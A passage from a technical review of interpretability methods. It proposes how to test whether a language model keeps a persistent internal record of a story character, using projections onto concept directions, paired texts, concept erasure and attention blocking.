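All four models' activations therefore carry some information about events at least four steps ahead, but the probes significantly outperformed both text predictors only for the next event. Anyone who has read half a story can reasonably guess what kind of thing will happen later, and the probes may have relied on similar clues, so the results for distant events are weak evidence of a plan.

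The advantage for the next event is more interesting because events were an average of 344 characters apart, or roughly 60 words. The probes were therefore detecting something well beyond the next few words. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this could still be information in the text that the embeddings failed to capture.

They also tried steering with the direction that predicts a change in relationships. In OLMo, adding it increased the share of such events in the story and subtracting it reduced their share, but only at the two highest strengths and with some loss of writing quality. In a smaller trial on Gemma, where the probes worked best, steering had no comparable effect. The researchers applied the direction at every token, so it may simply have made each passage more social as the model wrote it. Better evidence that the model carries a plan would be an intervention at one event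 that changed the next while leaving the text in between unchanged.

### Following a character through a generated story

The experiments on rhymes and events concern plans, as does the finding that emotion projections just before a reply predict its tone. The experiments on citrus fruits and word lists are closer to Mara's case because they concern content the prompt had already introduced, but that content was not a character. None of these studies follows a named entity through a long generated text.

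In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave Qwen3-14B captions of images and asked it to imagine the scenes. They checked whether captions of similar-looking images produced similar activations over the 128 tokens the model wrote. Activations averaged over all the tokens matched the images better than the activation at any single token, and the match improved when the model moved from general remarks to the scene itself. This suggests that each position contains only part of the description. But the study used the final layer, so the middle layers might contain a fuller record.

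Jung and colleagues' stories would suit a direct test because the activations come from every layer at the ends of sentences. The labels describe what kind of change occurs, but not which character it affects. If researchers also marked where each character appears, they could look for signs of an absent character in the activations between two mentions, and compare these with the activations after the character's last mention. A record of the character should be present in both cases, but a plan to bring the character back should be present only in the first.

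## How to test persistence by projecting activations onto a direction

To test persistence, we could change only the subject in many texts and follow it through sentences about something else. None of the experiments described so far does this, though it would be fairly easy. We would need a direction for the subject and pairs of texts that differ only in the subject, and we would project the activations at each later sentence onto that direction. Most of the effort would go into ruling out other explanations of the result.

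### Building a direction

To get a direction for Mara, a researcher could write several hundred short texts about her and copy each one with another woman in her place. Mara should keep a lighthouse in some texts and repair bicycles or teach chemistry in others, so that the direction doesn't come to represent lighthouses. The researcher runs all the texts through the model and records the residual stream at one layer, at the same places in each text. If $\mu_M$ is the mean activation for the texts about Mara and $\mu_O$ is the mean for the copies, the direction begins as

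$$\Delta\mu = \mu_M - \mu_O$$

Every text is in both groups, so most of what is unrelated to Mara cancels out. The researcher then finds the principal components of activations on neutral texts, removes the part of $\Delta\mu$ that lies along them, and scales the result to length one to get the direction *d*. Sofroniew and colleagues found that removing these components reduced token-to-token fluctuations in their emotion projections. But this step might also remove slowly changing content, so it would be sensible to run the test with and without it.

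This direction can show whether the model represents Mara, but not whether it represents her as patient. Testing for patience requires another direction, computed from texts in which many people are either patient or reckless. Varying the names keeps this second direction from representing any one person.

The mean difference ignores how much activations vary within each group. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared it with directions that take this variation into account:

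$$w_\lambda = \frac{(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu}{\lVert(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu\rVert}$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the groups, and $\lambda$ is a number the researcher chooses. If $\lambda$ is small, $w_\lambda$ gives little weight to dimensions along which texts in the same group differ a lot. As $\lambda$ grows, $w_\lambda$ approaches the mean difference.

Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To compare steering fairly, they set its strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. A test of persistence might therefore use an adjusted direction to detect faint traces of Mara and the mean difference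 to change what the model represents.

### Checking the direction

If *d* depends heavily on which texts the researcher wrote, a low projection in the storm sentences means little. To check this, the researcher can divide the topics into halves, compute a direction from each half and compare the two. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) did this for mean differences and for the weights of trained probes. For English texts in one model, the agreement at the last token was 0.86 for mean differences and 0.52 for probe weights. With activations averaged over the text, it was 0.72 and 0.18. Mean differences were less reliable for Yoruba texts, where their agreement at the last token was 0.11.

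The direction should also separate texts about Mara from their copies when the topics and wording are new. As a baseline, the researcher can repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels, and again with random directions. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses both controls and compares each result with the control's spread as well as its mean, because the two controls differ more in spread than in mean.

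*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates that two groups of activations can overlap considerably along the mean difference even when a linear classifier separates them fairly well. The overlap is less of a problem for paired texts, because much of the variation that causes it is the same in both members of a pair and disappears when the researcher subtracts one activation from the other.

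### Pairs of texts with the same continuation

The test uses new pairs of texts. Mara keeps the lighthouse in one text and Nora does in the other, but in the pairs for testing the patience direction, both texts are about Mara, who is patient in one and reckless in the other. In every pair, both texts then continue with the same sentences about a storm.

The two openings should have the same number of tokens, so that each word in the storm sentences has the same position in both texts. The storm sentences must not mention the subject, which rules out pronouns and phrases such as "the keeper". They should also be equally plausible after either opening. If a storm is more likely after a sentence about a reckless keeper, the activations might differ because the model assigns the storm a higher probability in that text.

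At "thunder", the two texts then have the same current word and the same storm before it, so only the opening can make the activations differ. The harbour and the sea wall evoke the topic equally in both texts, so they don't bias the comparison. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same design in their prompts about the anniversary party, but they had only one pair, and the opening was relevant to the party.

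Useful kinds of continuation include one that is only about weather, one that introduces a second character, and one that introduces two more. On the slot view, a new character should change how the model represents Mara, so these versions help to separate that view from the others.

### Why the model shouldn't write the continuations

If the model continued the two openings itself, it would write different texts. It might describe the patient keeper trimming the lamp and watching the boats come in, but describe a wreck after the opening about the reckless one. A higher projection onto "patient" in the first story could then come entirely from the words about the lamp, even if the activations retained no information from the opening. Removing every sentence that names Mara would not help, because the remaining sentences would still differ in ways that evoke her character.

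Testing on fixed texts instead of text the model writes itself probably makes little difference. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly Gemma-3-27B represented various answers as factual over the course of a conversation. The projections changed in similar ways when the model had written its own side of the conversation and when the researchers replayed a script from elsewhere. These results concern factuality, so they might not hold for characters.

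A researcher who wants to study writing in particular can have the model write one continuation after each opening, and then run both continuations after both openings. Each comparison is again between identical words. A continuation will usually fit its own opening better, but averaging the two comparisons removes part of this advantage.

### Measuring how much remains

Let $x^M_{i,k}$ be the activation in the Mara version of pair *i*, *k* sentences after the last mention of her, and let $x^N_{i,k}$ be the activation at the same word in the Nora version. With *n* pairs, the average gap in projection is

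$$D(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\cdot\left(x^M_{i,k} - x^N_{i,k}\right)$$

and the *retention* is the share of the original gap that is left:

$$R(k) = \frac{D(k)}{D(0)}$$

$D(0)$ is measured in the sentence that last mentions the subject. All measurements in a series should use the same kind of token, because activations at full stops differ from those at nouns. It is best to compute one series at full stops and another at mid-sentence words.

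Luo and colleagues also measured how much of a feature remains, but they averaged over ordinary documents, where later words can activate the feature again. In the paired texts, both versions have the same later words, so those words cannot create a gap by themselves.

The following figures are invented:

| Sentences after the last mention | Gap *D(k)* | Retention *R(k)* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1 |
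| 1 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.075 |

Suppose that, two sentences after the last mention, the gap across 100 pairs averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error is $0.25/\sqrt{100} = 0.025$, so the average is 12 standard errors above zero. This is very strong evidence that something about Mara remains, although more than nine tenths of the original gap is gone. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about one pair in nine would show no gap or a negative one. The pairs also have to be independent. If the same storm followed all 100 openings, the test would show only that the record lasts through that particular storm.

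A feature can therefore persist without making up much of the activation. Suppose that a typical activation has length 60. The part due to Mara two sentences later would then be only 0.5 percent as long as the whole activation. People could cite the 12 standard errors for the persistent-record view or the 0.5 percent for the local view, but they could avoid this dispute by agreeing before the test on how large *R(k)* has to be.

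Some studies report the cosine similarity between an activation and a direction instead of the projection. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in magnitude. This is because the cosine similarity between a unit vector and a fixed axis is one of the vector's coordinates, and the squared coordinates add up to 1, so they average $1/n$. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the magnitude expected by chance is about 0.02.

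In the invented example, Mara's effect on the cosine similarity two sentences later is only about 0.005. That is too small to detect in a single activation but easy to detect across 100 pairs, because nearly everything else cancels out. Unrelated activations in a real model can have a cosine similarity above 0.02, so directions computed from shuffled labels give a more realistic baseline.

### How the test can miss a record

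The gap along *d* can fall to zero because the model has started to represent Mara along another direction, as Bogdan and Lindsey found for the previous character in a list. To check for this, the researcher should compute a new direction from the storm sentences in half of the pairs and test it on the other half. If the new direction separates the two versions, the activations still contain information about the subject. The cosine similarity between the new direction and *d* then shows whether the model kept the original direction, and a value near chance would favour the slot view.

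The meaning of a direction can even reverse when the context changes. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction along which factual answers to yes-or-no questions had higher projections than non-factual ones when nothing came before the question. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it some reversed answers, the false answers had the higher projections. They made the direction more robust by including opposite-day prompts in the data used to find it. But in a conversation about consciousness, it still reversed for questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences, while projections for basic science questions stayed roughly the same.

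A consistently negative *D(k)* would therefore also be evidence of a record. If the sign varied from one storm to another, the average could be zero even if every text contained a record. The researcher could detect this by comparing the spread of the gaps with the spread for pairs in which neither woman is Mara. A larger spread around the same average would suggest that the model still distinguishes Mara.

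The test might also use the wrong layer. The middle of the network is a reasonable place to start, because Morand and colleagues reproduced names best from middle layers, and in Sadeghi and Becker's study probing worked almost as well at a layer 44 percent of the way up as at the best layer. But neither study tracked an entity through sentences about something else, so a full test should cover every layer. Reporting only the best layer's result would exaggerate the effect, so the researcher should choose the layer using some of the pairs and report the result on the rest.

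None of these checks finds a nonlinear record. A more flexible probe might, though flexibility brings problems of its own.

### How the test can find a record that isn't there

If the texts about Mara are mostly sea stories and the comparison texts are mostly about offices, *d* will represent the sea, and the projection onto it will stay high through the storm because of the setting rather than Mara. To prevent this when constructing *d*, the researcher can use copies of the Mara texts with another woman in her place as the comparison texts. The test can control for the same problem by comparing two versions of a story with the same setting and genre. The researcher can also measure the projection on sea stories without Mara and on stories about her set inland. If *d* represents Mara, the projection should be high only in the second group.

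A word that refers to Mara can reactivate her representation, and so can the model's prediction that such a word is coming. The researcher can rule out the first by checking the continuation for pronouns. The second is harder to rule out, especially at full stops, where the next word could easily be her name or a pronoun. The researcher can record the probability that the model gives to her name and pronouns at each position, and see whether the gap remains where they are very unlikely. A gap in the middle of "Rain drove across the harbour" would be much better evidence that the model keeps a record of Mara than a gap at the full stop.

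A sentence with "she" is still worth adding after the last measurement. If the projection onto *d* rises there, the direction still works that far from the opening, so a low projection during the storm is informative. Otherwise, the low projection might only mean that the direction has stopped working.

A trained probe can learn regularities of the dataset instead of anything about Mara. The emotion classifier that did well on dialogues but poorly on natural documents may have done this. The usual safeguard is a *control task*, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the insides of models, defines a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe learns random labels nearly as well as the real ones, its success on the real task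 is poor evidence about the model.

The test needs a separate control for position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. This preserves any overall relationship between position and label, so a probe that relies only on position does as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a classifier that uses only the surface of the text. In the paired design, such a classifier performs at chance on the storm passage because the words are identical. All positions from a pair should be in the same set, training or test, because otherwise a probe could recognize a storm passage it saw in training.

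Controls can also strengthen a positive result. Morand and colleagues repeated their test using random three-token sequences instead of names. Phi-2 reproduced almost two thirds of the names from the activation at the last token but only 9 percent of the random sequences, so the method evidently does not recover just any recent text.

### Erasing the direction and blocking the original

A gap that survives all these checks shows that information about Mara can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test use, the researcher can add a question after the storm sentences about what Mara was like and measure how much more probable "patient" is than "reckless" as the answer. The experiment combines erasing the patience direction from the activations at the storm sentences with blocking attention from the question to the opening sentence.

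If the storm sentences hold a usable record of Mara's patience, the results should be:

| | Storm sentences unchanged | Direction erased in the storm sentences |
|---|---|---|
| **Question can attend to the opening** | Correct | Correct, using the opening |
| **Question can't attend to the opening** | Correct, using the record | Wrong |

If erasing alone has no effect, this is weak evidence against a record, because the model can read the opening instead. If blocking the opening alone makes the model fail, the model has no record good enough to answer from. This was the result that He and colleagues obtained for names. If the model still succeeds after both changes, the information might remain along directions the researcher didn't erase, or the model might be guessing from the question.

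Erasing a single direction seldom removes a fact completely. The simplest method subtracts the activation's component along *d*, which gives $x' = x - (d\cdot x)\,d$. But if a model writes the same fact *y* into two coordinates, so that $x = (y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first, erasing that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. A new probe can then read the fact from the second coordinate.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) showed that this happens in practice. The networks were mostly small and trained on tasks such as reporting whether the number of ones so far in a series of digits is odd or even. After erasing the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the same activations. In 58 of 60 runs, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

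Jiang then repeatedly trained a probe and erased its direction, until either no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. On two tasks, erasing one direction had reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9 percent. Erasing the larger set reduced it by between 78 and 98 percent in nine of ten cases, while erasing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9 percent. So erasing only one direction would have led to the wrong conclusion about whether the networks used the information. But the full procedure may not be practical in large language models. Even in pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, the probes usually still beat chance after Jiang had erased 256 directions.

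*Least-squares concept erasure*, or LEACE, removes everything that a linear probe could use in one step. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives its form for a single number, such as a score for patience:

$$r(x) = x - \frac{w\cdot(x-\mu)}{w\cdot\sigma}\,\sigma, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations, and $\sigma$ is the covariance between the activations and the number. On the data used to fit $r$, no linear prediction of the number from $r(x)$ has a lower squared error than the best constant guess.

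But when the researchers applied it inside a transformer that processes astronomical data, after one attention step a probe could decode the erased property almost as well as before. In the lighthouse passage, attention could likewise copy the erased information from the opening back into the storm sentences. A researcher therefore has to erase the information again after every layer and confirm with a new probe that it is gone.

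An eraser may also fail on text unlike its training data. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) used LEACE to remove information about a sentence's language, but a classifier could still identify the language almost 100 percent of the time when the eraser had not been fitted on it. An eraser for Mara's patience should therefore be fitted to storm sentences, not to sentences about her, particularly if the slot view is right. Fitting the eraser, training the new probe and testing that probe require separate texts.

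The best layer for measuring *D(k)* may not be the best one for the intervention. In a version of Pythia-160M that Jiang trained to track nested brackets, probes were most accurate at the last of 12 layers, but erasing a direction did the most damage at the eighth.

### Which positions to block

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, researchers studied how a model that takes images as well as text answers questions about a picture. One word in the question names a shape, and the researchers blocked attention to this word from different places. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports how often the answer stayed the same:

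| Positions that couldn't attend to the word | Answers kept |
|---|---|
| Only the last one | 99.7% |
| Only those between the word and the last one | 90.6% |
| Every later position | 25.3% |

The information reached the last position both directly and through the tokens in between, and either route was usually enough. A researcher who blocked only the direct route could have wrongly concluded that the model hardly needed the word.

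A researcher could make the same mistake with Mara by blocking only the last token of the question. The question's other tokens can still read "patient" in the opening and pass it on, so a correct answer wouldn't show whether the storm sentences carry that information. Blocking every later position doesn't test this either, because the storm sentences could then never receive any information about Mara, and the model would have to guess. But it provides a baseline for guessing and shows whether the block leaks.

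To test for a record, the researcher should block attention from the whole question and the answer to the opening sentence, but let the storm sentences attend to it. The block should cover the entire opening sentence, since the words after "patient" might hold copies of it. It should also apply at every layer. The model reproduced the exact name much more often when He and colleagues let the words in between attend to the name again in only two of 36 layers.

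There are two common ways to block attention. A head turns its scores $s_{ij}$ into weights with the formula

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

Researchers often block a word by setting its score to minus infinity, as in *Back to the Question* (2026). This makes the word's weight zero but raises the other weights, because they must sum to one. He et al. instead set the word's weight to zero after all the weights have been calculated, which leaves the others unchanged. The remaining weights then sum to less than one, which is also unusual for the model. A result is more convincing if it holds with both methods.

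Blocking attention can also damage the model more generally. Many heads attend strongly to the first token of a text, whatever it is, and *All for One* (2025) found that removing this attention severely reduced performance. "Mara" is the first word of the lighthouse passage, so the researcher should put a neutral sentence before it. As another control, the researcher can follow the approach of *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) and block other connections in the same layers, such as those from the question to an equally long sentence about the boats.

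Finally, the storm sentences might only guide attention to the opening, as He and colleagues concluded for the words after a name. If erasing content from the storm sentences makes the answer worse while the opening is still available, the researcher should check whether the question's tokens now attend less to the opening. If restoring that attention also restores the answer, the storm sentences were guiding attention rather than storing Mara's patience.

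### What each view predicts

The predictions for the slot view assume that it works for stories as it does for Bogdan and Lindsey's lists.

| Test | Persistent-record view | Local view | Slot view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap along Mara's original direction during the storm | Shrinks but stays clearly above zero | Falls to about zero | Falls to about zero if the storm takes up a slot; otherwise stays high |
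| New direction computed from the storm sentences | Detects Mara and resembles the original | Doesn't detect her | Detects her; nearly orthogonal to the original if the storm takes up a slot |
| Positions where her name is very unlikely to come next | Gap remains | No gap | Gap remains, possibly along the new direction |
| A second character replaces the storm | Little change in how the model represents Mara | Mara fades unless she is relevant | Mara moves to the prior-entity direction |
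| Two more characters follow | Mara fades slowly | Mara fades unless she is relevant | Mara fades sharply, unless she came first in the text |
| The word "she" after the storm | Projection rises from a level already above zero | Projection rises from about zero | Mara returns to the current-entity direction |
| Question about her trait, with the opening blocked | Often correct | Wrong | Probably wrong |
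| The same question, with her trait also erased from later sentences | Wrong | Still wrong | Still wrong |
| Question whether she and the next character have opposite traits, with her trait erased from that character's sentence | Probably less accurate | Little change if the model compares them only when asked | Less accurate |
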